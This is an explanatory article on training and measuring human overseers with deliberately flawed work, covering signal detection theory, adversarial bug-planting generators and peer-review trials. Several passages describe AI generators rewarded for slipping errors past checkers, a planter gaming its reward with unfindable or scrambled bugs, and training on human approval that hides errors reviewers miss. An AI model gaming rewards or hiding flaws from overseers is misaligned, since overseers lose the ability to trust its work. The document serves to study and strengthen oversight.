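# Training human overseers on machine-generated subtly flawed work

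## What the practice is and how error detection is measured

Training with planted flaws teaches overseers by having them practise on work that contains deliberate errors. An overseer is a person or AI system whose job is to judge whether a piece of work is sound. Editors, code reviewers, radiologists and baggage screeners are all overseers, and so is anyone who checks an AI system's output before relying on it. AI systems produce a growing share of the work that needs checking, and they can also produce the practice material, since a language model can insert a subtle mistake into a correct solution on request. The person or model that produces the flawed work is the generator. A planted flaw is an error whose place and nature are known to whoever planted it, while a natural flaw is one that arose without anyone intending it.

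A small example from programming shows what such material looks like. Suppose a game needs a board, which the program stores as a list of rows, each row being a list of zeros. A correct function in the language Python is:

```
def make_board(rows, cols):
    return [[0] * cols for _ in range(rows)]
```

The generator changes the last line:

```
def make_board(rows, cols):
    return [[0] * cols] * rows
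```

Both functions return grids that look the same, so a test that only prints the empty board or counts its rows will pass either way. The correct function builds a new row on every pass through the loop. The altered one builds a single row and fills the board with references to it, so when a player marks the top row, the mark appears in all the others. Batchelder, in *Names and values*, sets two such lines side by side because they are easy to confuse. Programmers also make this mistake on their own, so a planted flaw can be identical to a natural one. The Python manual explains a three-element version of the mistake and notes that it "often haunts new Python programmers".

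A reviewer who meets this function in an exercise should learn that the bug comes from the outer multiplication, which repeats the same row. The correct version also contains `[0] * cols`, which is harmless because a program cannot alter a number in place the way it can alter a row. A reviewer who learns only to distrust every multiplied list will catch this bug but also reject good code. Measuring the effect of training largely means distinguishing that reviewer from one who understands the error and so catches the bug while accepting the correct version.

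The main attraction of planted flaws is that whoever planted them knows where they are and can tell a trainee within seconds whether a verdict was right. A reviewer at work may hear about a missed bug months later, or never. Labels for natural errors are also expensive, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* for long chains of reasoning, where even finding the faulty step takes expert time. The trainer also decides how often errors appear, so a fault found in one of a thousand real items can appear in every second practice item. However, the trainer is only sure of the planted flaws. If the "sound" items contain natural flaws that nobody noticed, a trainee who finds one will be told that the item was fine.

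### Training, testing and keeping attention up

People use planted flaws for three purposes, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another. In training, overseers practise on planted flaws and receive feedback, in the hope that they will check better after the planting stops. In testing, researchers use planted flaws to measure how well overseers detect errors. In live work, an organisation can mix planted flaws into the real items to keep the people checking them alert.

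*FindTheFlaws* is a set of five datasets for testing overseers, with sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flaws are errors that models made unprompted. The researchers asked models to introduce the others, and human experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. For most of the tasks, Recchia and colleagues score both whether the overseer calls a flawed solution flawed and whether the overseer names the actual error. The second score matters because an overseer who rejects the faulty `make_board` for its lack of comments would, on the first score alone, get credit for finding the bug.

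Reviewers who diagnose an error correctly may still not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among the outputs of an AI judge of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the outputs. When given one planted error and one correct output, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. They detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI output was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. These figures describe how well experts check an AI judge and are not evidence that seeing planted errors made them better at it.

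Known flaws can also be inserted into live work. Airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images, and researchers have tried similar insertions in medical screening, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials brought no gain in sensitivity over double screening. Such a scheme could succeed without improving anyone's skill, if it kept people looking harder while it ran. Assistance from an AI critic, a model trained to point out flaws in another's work, also differs from training, because it may help a reviewer catch more errors while it is switched on without making the reviewer more skilled.

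### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Two rates fully describe the performance of an overseer who must either flag or pass each item. The hit rate is the share of flawed items the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Subtracting each rate from 1 gives the share of flawed items missed and the share of sound items correctly passed.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, explains how hit and false-alarm rates arise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Every item gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, and the overseer flags the item when that impression exceeds a cut-off. Flawed items give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary enough that some sound items seem more wrong than some flawed ones. In the paper's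 example, the average impression is 0 for noise (here, sound items) and 2 for signals (flawed items), measured in standard deviations, and the cut-off is 0.5. The overseer then flags 93% of the flawed items and 31% of the sound ones. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. The overseer can increase hits while reducing false alarms only if the impressions from flawed and sound items overlap less.

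Two numbers capture this. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and tells how well the overseer separates flawed from sound work. The response criterion, c, tells how much suspicion the overseer needs before raising an alarm. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

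The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.10) is −1.28 and z(0.69) is about 0.50. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. When c is 0, the cut-off is midway between the two averages. The overseer is reluctant to flag items if c is positive and ready to flag them if it is negative. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

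Percent correct mixes sensitivity, measured by d′, with bias, the tendency to say yes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% and 50%. Their scores are 84% and 74% correct, but both have a d′ of 2, and the second person is only more willing to say yes. Equal scores can also come with different values of d′. In a comparison from the University of Birmingham, doctors and an automated system both reach 80% correct, but d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the system. A test that contains only flawed items is worse still, because an overseer who flags everything scores 100%.

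AI checkers, like people, need to be measured on false alarms as well as detections, and this is perhaps even more important for AI. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to separate generated faces from photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96% of the generated portraits and Claude Fable 5 recognised all of them, but Opus 4.8 also called 68% of the real photographs AI-made, against 23% for Fable 5. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and judged nearly everything real. The human age groups from the twenties to the sixties all had a c near 0, meaning they had little bias towards either answer.

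d′ is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot tell from simple flag-or-pass data whether they do. A small change in d′ that comes with a large change in c therefore deserves some caution. Graded ratings let researchers calculate the area under the ROC curve (a plot of hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off), which needs fewer assumptions. The 77% from *EduPanel* is such an area. Researchers also have to adjust rates of 0% or 100%, because z has no finite value there. One common adjustment adds 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind.

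### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer sees 200 items, of which 20 are flawed. Before training, the reviewer flags 10 of the flawed items and 18 of the 180 sound ones. Course A and Course B both raise the hit rate, the share of flawed items flagged, from 50% to 69%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught, of 20 | Sound items flagged, of 180 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
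| Before training | 50% | 10% | 10 | 18 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After Course A | 69% | 22% | about 14 | about 40 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| After Course B | 69% | 10% | about 14 | 18 | 1.78 | 0.39 |

If a study reported only hits, the two courses would look equally good. But Course A did not change d′. It made the reviewer more suspicious, so the reviewer catches four more flaws but raises 22 more false alarms. Telling the reviewer to be stricter might have had the same effect. After Course B, the reviewer also catches four more flaws, but without raising more false alarms, which shows that the reviewer has learned to better distinguish flawed work from sound work. c falls after Course B even though the reviewer flags no more sound work than before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and that midpoint shifted when the averages moved apart.

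Percent correct would also be misleading here. It starts at 86%, falls to 77% after Course A and rises to 88% after Course B, but a reviewer who approved all 200 items without opening them would score 90%.

Testing one reviewer on 20 flawed items also gives too little data. Each item moves the hit rate by five percentage points, and the standard error of every d′ in the table is about 0.3, so a rise of 0.5 in one person's d′ could easily be luck. Trials need many people, many flawed items, or both.

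*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a real result that resembles Course B. The trainers showed intelligence analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mixture that might well have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved by −0.12, a slight lean towards "AI" that was not statistically significant. The analysts became better at telling AI-generated images from real ones, and a change in suspicion cannot account for most of the gain.

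### Prevalence, and why people miss rare flaws

Prevalence is the share of items that are flawed. It was 10% in the worked example, but it is well below 1% in cancer screening and at airport checkpoints. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first experiment on the subject, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

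The evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their criterion shifts, rather than because they stop seeing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. At low prevalence, the criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be somewhat too high. A leading account of these misses distinguishes two thresholds: searchers demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may also give up the search sooner.

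Demanding more evidence before flagging an item is not necessarily careless. To minimise total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally, an overseer should flag an item only when the impression it gives is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where p is the prevalence of flawed work. That ratio is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 9 at 10%. At 10%, the untrained reviewer in the table, with a d′ of 1.28, would make the fewest errors by flagging so rarely that the hit rate drops to about 14%. This policy is bad only because misses usually do more harm than false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as nine false alarms, the best cut-off at 10% prevalence returns to the midpoint.

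Feedback strengthens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when searchers learned the result of every trial, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This matters for training with planted flaws, whose advantages include immediate feedback and a prevalence the trainer can choose. If half the items in an exercise are flawed, people will probably flag more readily, which will raise their hit rate during the exercise even if they haven't learned to recognise anything. They may become reluctant to flag again when they return to work, where flaws are rare. A fair comparison therefore keeps prevalence the same before and after training.

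False alarms are also more of a burden when flaws are rare. If 1% of items are flawed, a stack of 2,000 contains 20 flawed ones. The reviewer from Course B would still catch about 14 of them but would also raise 198 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 15 would be justified. After Course A, about one in 33 would be, and colleagues might reasonably start ignoring the flags.

### Three questions for every study

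The first question about any study of planted flaws is whether sensitivity rose, meaning that reviewers got better at telling flawed work from sound work. A higher hit rate alone doesn't show this, because reviewers can also catch more flaws by becoming more suspicious of everything. The study must include sound items and report false alarms, or use another measure that greater suspicion cannot inflate.

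A test given right after a course may measure fresh memory of the examples or temporary alertness. Only a later test, with items the trainees have not seen, can show whether the skill lasted.

The hardest question is whether the gain transferred to natural flaws. Planting can leave an artefact, a trace that lets trainees spot the flaw without understanding the error. In the `make_board` exercise, this might be a comment that still describes the original line. Trainees who learn to spot such traces will raise their d′ on every further test made by the same generator, but they may get no better at finding errors that nobody planted. To find out, a researcher needs a test set of natural flaws with reliable labels, which is the expensive material that planting was meant to replace.

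## Theoretical reasons to expect success or failure

Theories from machine learning and the psychology of learning give good reasons to expect that people and AI systems can learn from planted flaws. They also explain how scores in the course could keep rising without the training improving anyone's work.

### Labels from a generator that knows what it changed

A generator can supply thousands of exercises with answer keys by altering correct solutions, because making an error can take a single edit, whereas finding one in existing work takes skill and time. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), for example, a model corrupts part of its own correct reasoning on a problem with a known answer, then has to reach that answer despite the corruption.

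Labelling an edited program as flawed is correct only if the edit breaks something. A generator that renamed a variable throughout `make_board` would have changed the function without harming it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by running tests. In its system, one model both plants bugs in real programs and repairs them. A bug counts only if some tests that passed on the original program fail on the altered one. The system also restores each altered file separately to check that each contributes to the failure. After this training, the model solved more real software issues, gaining 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks, and outperformed a version trained on human-provided issue descriptions and tests. This is encouraging for transfer, but it is only indirect evidence about human overseers. The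 model was always told that there was something to repair, so the benchmarks don't measure false alarms.

Planting flaws in work saves an expert's time only if the flaws can be confirmed without an expert, and prose has no test suite that could do this. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) trains a detector to recognise statements that a source document contradicts or fails to support. The generator gets a higher reward when the detector misses its false statements, and it can cheat by writing true ones, which the detector rightly passes. To prevent this, the system checks whether the statement leaves out the known correct answer or introduces a name that appears in neither the question nor the document. The researchers read ten samples from each version of the system and found that nine of the ten supposed errors were real with all the safeguards on, while none were real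 without the checks. A detector trained on samples like the latter would learn to reject sound work. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, but the contrast is large.

### A generator that adapts to its checker

A fixed set of exercises gets easier as the trainee improves, but the generator-detector argument holds that a generator trained against the checker can keep the exercises hard. If the generator is rewarded whenever a flaw escapes the checker, it will produce more flaws of the kind that this checker misses. The checker then trains on those flaws and improves, so the generator has to find a different weak point to keep earning rewards. Nobody needs to know the weak points in advance. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) describes a bug-finding system, BugLab, that worked this way. One model chose which bugs to plant, a detector trained on the results together with the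 unmodified programs, and the first model then learned to produce whatever the detector had found hardest. Prover-verifier games, which pit a model that writes persuasive solutions against one that checks them, rest on a similar idea.

The reward needs a limit, because a flaw that nobody can ever find teaches nothing. Yang and colleagues have the detector judge each planted error ten times. If r is the share of correct verdicts, the generator receives:

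reward = 1 − r if r is above 0, and 0 if r is 0

An error that the detector catches once in ten attempts therefore scores 0.9, one that it catches nine times in ten scores 0.1, and one that it never catches scores 0.

To test whether adaptation matters, Yang and colleagues compared this generator with one that never changed, giving both detectors the same amount of training. They scored the detectors on eleven existing sets of checking tasks, using a measure that penalises both misses and unjustified flags. The detector began at 82.5 out of 100. With the adapting generator it reached 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two, a gain of less than two points. With the fixed generator it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, perhaps because it had learned patterns specific to that generator. The fall is strong evidence against training for long on one unchanging source, at least for the one small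 model tested.

Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the bug-planting model only for valid bugs worked almost as well as also rewarding it for how often its bugs defeated the solver. They suspect that the planter can learn too little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy success rate. Training on a stored collection of earlier bugs worked less well than continuing to plant new ones, so fresh bugs seem to matter more than deliberately targeting the solver's weak points.

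A model that plants errors can also escape detection without making them subtle. Wei and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable planter could make a program fail at random and then scramble the code so that nobody could find the cause. It could also keep making one narrow task harder, for example by setting ever longer multiplications. Either way, it would earn its reward while the solver learned nothing useful. Wei and colleagues' remedy is to base the bugs on a large and varied set of real programs and to stop the planter from drifting far from its original instructions. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) adds a safeguard by giving the model that diagnoses errors a larger reward when its diagnosis leads to a successful correction, so a lucky guess that something is wrong earns less than a useful explanation.

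Training the generator against human trainees is also difficult because it may need thousands of verdicts to learn which flaws people miss, far more than a class of reviewers can supply. An AI checker could replace the reviewers, but the generator would then learn which flaws the checker misses, and people may not miss the same ones.

### Contrast and feedback

Research on category learning supports having trainees compare a sound item with an almost identical flawed one. *What you learn is more than what you see* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2015) reviews experiments on the order in which people study examples. In one, learners who saw works by twelve painters in alternation were better at attributing new paintings than those who saw each painter's works in a block. Later experiments added time between works by the same painter without mixing the painters. This did not produce the same benefit,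 so spacing alone cannot explain the advantage of alternation. Carvalho and Goldstone propose that learners compare each example with the one before and, when the two belong to different categories, attend to what distinguishes them.

Alternation helps most when the categories look alike, and sound work looks very much like subtly flawed work. The two versions of `make_board` differ in one line, so a trainee who sees them side by side has few irrelevant differences to consider. An adaptive generator may produce closer pairs over time. *DUEL* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims about images, includes a proposition that true and false claims become more similar in wording as the verifier improves. The derivation relies partly on a bonus the designers added for small edits, so the result does not follow from competition alone.

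Hammer and colleagues, as described by Carvalho and Goldstone, argue that comparing two items from different categories can show what separates the categories but not how much the members of one category may vary. A reviewer who has studied only the `make_board` pair may therefore distrust every multiplied list. Including many varied examples of sound work in the training would fix this.

Flawed work is also a loose category, since two bugs with the same cause can look quite different on the page. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* notes that grouping examples often works better when learners must extract a common rule from dissimilar cases. A course might therefore show several shared-reference bugs in a row, so that trainees see their common cause, and pair each bug with its correct version, so that they learn to tell the two apart. *Learning Natural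 Categories* complicates the explanation further, since researchers have found that alternation helps even in tasks that require no contrast.

Training on pairs of flawed and correct work can teach the wrong skill, because reviewers at work rarely have a correct version to compare against. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) taught novices to grade fat in liver ultrasound images on a seven-point scale. Ninety people practised grading one liver at a time, and their average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade. In a separate experiment, 71 people practised choosing which of two livers had a given grade, and their error on the same grading test fell by only about 0.3. The second group saw fewer images of each liver, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also suspect that skill at comparing did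 not carry over fully to grading. Overseers who train on pairs should probably go on to practise with single items.

The evidence on feedback more clearly favours planted flaws. Marris and colleagues cite earlier findings that immediate feedback, which planted flaws make possible, is essential for learning to interpret radiology images. They also cite studies in which marking the abnormality's location, for example with an arrow, improved learning more than feedback that only said "correct" or "incorrect". A generator that recorded its edit can mark the location of the flaw automatically.

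### The distance between planted and natural flaws

All of this concerns learning the planted flaws. Machine-learning theory has a standard result on what happens when a classifier trains on one source of examples and then works on another, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts it among the cornerstones of its field. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any decision rule h that the learner might adopt:

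ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on the source, the training material with its planted flaws, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target, the real work with its natural flaws. The distance term, ½d, is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules the learner might adopt, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The constant λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule could achieve. In practice researchers estimate d from samples, which adds a margin that shrinks as the samples grow.

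Training lowers only ε_S, the trainee's error on the course material. Even a trainee who made no mistakes in the course would have no guarantee of doing well at work, because the distance between course and workplace material depends on how the flaws got there. A difference in how common flaws are also adds to this distance, even if the individual flaws are identical. λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on both, becomes large when the same judgement is right in one setting and wrong in the other. This could happen if the course material contained many unnoticed natural flaws that the answer key listed as sound. No rule could then do well in both settings, and training on planted flaws alone could not be expected to produce a good reviewer.

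The bound only sets an upper limit on error, so a large distance makes failure possible but doesn't show that it is likely. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues found that distance was informative. They trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews, and the classifiers made errors on clothing reviews more often when the training reviews came from more distant products.

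#### What an artefact does to the scores

Suppose that half of the planted flaws in a course have an artefact, such as an outdated comment, that natural flaws never have. Trainees learn to spot it and catch 95% of the flaws that have it. They still catch 40% of the rest, as they did before the course.

| | Share with artefact | Hit rate | d′ if 10% of sound items raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
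| Planted flaws | 50% | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Natural flaws | 0% | 40% | 1.03 |

The trainees seem to have improved by 27.5 percentage points, but they are no better at their actual work. Measuring false alarms doesn't reveal this, because d′ on the planted flaws also rises. The outcome could be worse than the table shows if trainees who rely on the artefact stop looking for anything else and their hit rate on natural flaws drops below 40%.

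This failure is consistent with the bound. If the planted and natural flaws differ only in the artefact, the distance term for the flawed items is 0.5. The miss rate in training is 32.5%, so the upper bound on the miss rate for natural flaws is 82.5% plus λ. The actual miss rate on natural flaws is 60%.

Ben-David and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They estimate the distance by training a second classifier to tell which source an example came from. A trainer could do the same with planted and natural flaws, which requires examples of natural flaws but no new judgments about which work is sound. If the classifier separates them easily, the planting has left traces that the trainer can look for. Failure to separate them is weaker evidence that the two kinds of flaw are alike, because another classifier or a person might still notice a difference.

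An adaptive generator should remove some artefacts by itself. Under the reward that Yang and colleagues use, a flaw with the artefact would earn 0.05 in this example and a flaw without it 0.60, so the generator would soon stop leaving that trace. The reward would not push it to remove traces that the checker had not yet learned to use. Competition alone also does not ensure that the flaws are realistic, and *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) raises this doubt about BugLab, which trained without any real bugs. Experiments that measure the gap between planted and natural flaws test such doubts.

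Trainers can also plant more realistic flaws. When Wei and colleagues asked their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The model learned more from exercises that removed whole sections of code, and most from a mix of these and exercises that undid past changes to a project, which can bring back bugs that programmers once made. The researchers also turned the model's own failed repairs into new exercises. These contain on-policy errors, which are mistakes a model makes without being asked to.

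Mixing natural flaws with planted ones also helps, until there are enough natural flaws to train on alone. Ben-David and colleagues calculated the best weighting of source examples (here, planted flaws) and target examples (natural flaws). In an illustration close to their review data, adding any source data made the expected result worse once there were more than about 3,130 labelled target examples. That figure applies to a simple classifier, not to people, but planted flaws should still be most useful where labelled natural flaws are scarce.

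### Errors that survive human approval

The natural flaws in AI output may differ systematically from the mistakes that a trainer would think to plant. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Much of that research requires judgements that have no clear standard of correctness and that people often get wrong. Developers train models partly on human approval. This training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, but not those in work they approve because they missed the flaw. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that people miss.

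A hypothetical calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model makes 100 conspicuous errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 100 inconspicuous errors, of which they catch 20%, so they catch 50% overall. If training the model then removes exactly the errors they caught, it will make 20 conspicuous errors and 80 inconspicuous ones. The same reviewers, no less skilled, would catch only 32% of these. A course with equal numbers of each kind would prepare them for the old model's mix of errors rather than the new one's.

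Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would. Their example is an agent that tests whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal, and names the test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily understand this mistake but might never think to look for it. If trainers plant only errors people tend to make, reviewers will get no practice at finding this kind.

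Both points are arguments rather than measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI output are still fairly easy to catch. The argument is also stronger against planting unrealistic errors than against planting errors at all. A generator rewarded for getting errors past human reviewers is under much the same pressure as a model trained on their approval, so it should exploit many of the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI assistance. They intend it to catalogue the errors that slip through, but the catalogue could also be used to teach reviewers. It would need regular updates, because once reviewers learned to catch those errors, further training on their approval would favour whatever they still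 missed.

### Flaws beyond the generator or the trainee

A generator can damage work it does not fully understand. For example, it can reverse an inequality in a proof it could not have written, and the proof will probably fail. But the argument might hold either way, so the generator may be unable to determine whether the change matters, and it cannot explain the consequence to a trainee. Flaws that depend on a deep misconception are harder still to generate, because a generator with the same misconception will mistake the flawed version for the sound one.

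Someone or something else must then confirm the flaw. In software, running the program can provide much of this confirmation, even if the planter has misunderstood the program. *SWE-growth* (2026) vets planted bugs this way. It also has a separate teacher model, which does not change during training, attempt each repair under the same limits as the student. If the teacher succeeds where the student fails, the task is evidently possible and the student has something to learn from it. Outside software, the available checks restrict what a generator can usefully plant. In Yang and colleagues' system, the generator earns no reward for a false statement that keeps the correct answer and introduces no new names, however misleading the statement is.

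The trainee's understanding sets another limit. Yang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both give the generator no reward for flaws that the checker never catches, for the good reason that such flaws may be invalid or impossible to learn from. But this also steers the generator away from the checker's complete blind spots, where an overseer most needs to improve. A human trainee could still learn from such a flaw if someone explained it, so a course for people need not follow this rule as long as a more knowledgeable person has confirmed the explanation.

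Training should probably start with work that experts can judge and novices cannot. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for testing oversight methods, because the expert's verdict gives a known answer to check against. They also suggest completed research problems whose results became available only after the AI system's training cutoff. A trainer could use either kind of task to test whether practice helps people detect errors they previously could not.

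Neither kind covers arguments that no living expert can follow, which Bowkis and colleagues expect may become necessary for very capable AI. A trainer could only hope that skill learned on checkable work carries over to these arguments. Nobody can measure that directly without a way to evaluate the harder task, a problem Bowkis and colleagues note for AI agents trained on easier substitutes.

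## Training trials with errors planted in manuscripts and other text

Peer reviewers are overseers who judge research papers before a journal publishes them. Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a paper that has already passed review. The largest trial of peer reviewer training used this method at the BMJ, a general medical journal.

### The BMJ trial

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, removed the authors' names and changed the titles. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. They randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers (609 in their first report, 607 in a later one) to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training. Reviewers who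 returned it received the second paper two to three months after the training, and those who returned that one received the third about six months later.

Both courses taught what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. They included practical exercises, but the planted errors were used mainly to test participants. The trial therefore shows whether a short course in appraisal helps people find planted errors, but it provides much less evidence on whether practising on such errors would help them.

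Reviewers missed most of the errors at every stage. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which makes the hit rate about 30% throughout. The groups were alike on the first paper and differed afterwards:

| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
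|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers found an average of one more major error than the untrained reviewers, and the workshop group found 0.83 more. Both differences were statistically significant, but even the self-taught reviewers missed almost six of the nine errors. Editors also rated the quality of the reviews on a five-point scale. The self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4-point difference that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

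Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent on the third paper. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, which suggests they had not forgotten their training, but the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved faster. The third paper may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have learned something from the errors in the first two. The remaining gaps, of 0.66 and 0.47 errors, were not significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

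A later Cochrane review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, was slightly more favourable, apparently based on the same data. It summarises ten randomised trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial of 418 reviewers, those with training found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and those without found 2.7. These figures match the BMJ reviewers' results on the third paper if the two trained groups are combined. The larger combined group makes the estimated gain of 0.55 errors more precise (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane concludes, with low certainty, that training may slightly improve error detection. Some of the advantage therefore probably lasted, but it was only about half an error out of nine.

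One reason for caution is that many reviewers dropped out, which led Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, to judge the trial to be at high risk of bias. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group did not return the second review because they had never opened the package. If so, the more diligent reviewers remained in that group, which would make the package seem more effective than it was.

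In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups. They were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. Any reviewer of a trial knows to check randomisation, but noticing problems of context probably depends more on knowing the field. Schroter and colleagues had chosen papers about medical records and communication, topics that apply to all areas of health care but were outside many reviewers' expertise.

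### Better detection or readier rejection

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for papers this poor, so the trained reviewers were right more often. But the test contained no sound papers, so it can't provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

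The trial's results are consistent with the course having made reviewers better at telling flawed papers from sound ones, more inclined to reject any paper, or some of both. Suppose that untrained reviewers would have rejected 20% of sound papers. If the self-taught reviewers would have done the same, the difference between 76% and 92% on the second paper represents a gain of 0.70 in d′, which is substantial. If they would have rejected 44% of sound papers, d′ would be the same in both groups, and the course would only have lowered their response criterion.

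The number of errors found is better evidence of skill because it counts only problems that a reviewer named. However, a reviewer who raises more objections will still identify more of the planted errors by chance, and the trial did not measure how many objections were unfounded. Rejection was not just a matter of temperament, since reviewers who rejected a paper had also found more of its errors. More than 60% of them had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject.

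The change over time suggests that the criterion moved too. Between the second paper and the third, the self-taught group's lead in errors found shrank from 1.00 to 0.66, while its lead in rejections barely changed, from 16 to 17 percentage points. Trainees seem to have kept their severity better than their skill at finding errors, although these averages are too uncertain to be sure.

Error counts can also understate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who reviewed for one of the journal's planted-error experiments, later wrote in *Times Higher Education* that she had sent a quick paragraph with enough criticism to reject the paper. The researchers never asked her for a fuller list. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. If training helped reviewers find those errors sooner, the error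 count would not capture that benefit.

The test also did not much resemble ordinary reviewing. The reviewers knew that the papers belonged to a study. Some found the original articles online, realised that someone had corrupted the text, and so looked harder for errors. Editors at the BMJ would not normally send out a paper with so many serious faults for review. It remains unknown whether the trained reviewers became any better at finding one natural flaw in an otherwise respectable submission.

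### Practising on flawed manuscripts

*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller trial, which enrolled 78 trainee neurologists at nine American hospital programmes. Each was to review five published papers, one every two months. The researchers had planted ten errors in each paper to illustrate points from a curriculum in statistics and research methods. A randomly chosen half of the trainees also had a mentor who was to discuss each completed review with them.

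Scores on a test of statistical knowledge fell from 66% before the course to 55% after it, but the two tests used different questions, so the second may just have been harder. Scores fell by 8.5 points for trainees with a mentor and by 13.9 for those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Review quality did not improve either, averaging 3.46 on a five-point scale for the first paper and 3.15 for the last. Mentored trainees did not score significantly higher than the others on the last paper.

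This is weak evidence against practice on planted flaws. Only 21 of the 78 trainees finished all five reviews, and those with mentors who answered a questionnaire had attended an average of 2.8 of the four planned meetings. The last paper drew 44 reviews, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Since both groups practised on the planted errors, comparing them tests the mentoring, not the practice. Most importantly, Wong and colleagues' outcomes were knowledge and the general quality of reviews, not the number of planted errors found, so a trainee could have become better at spotting errors without any change in these scores.

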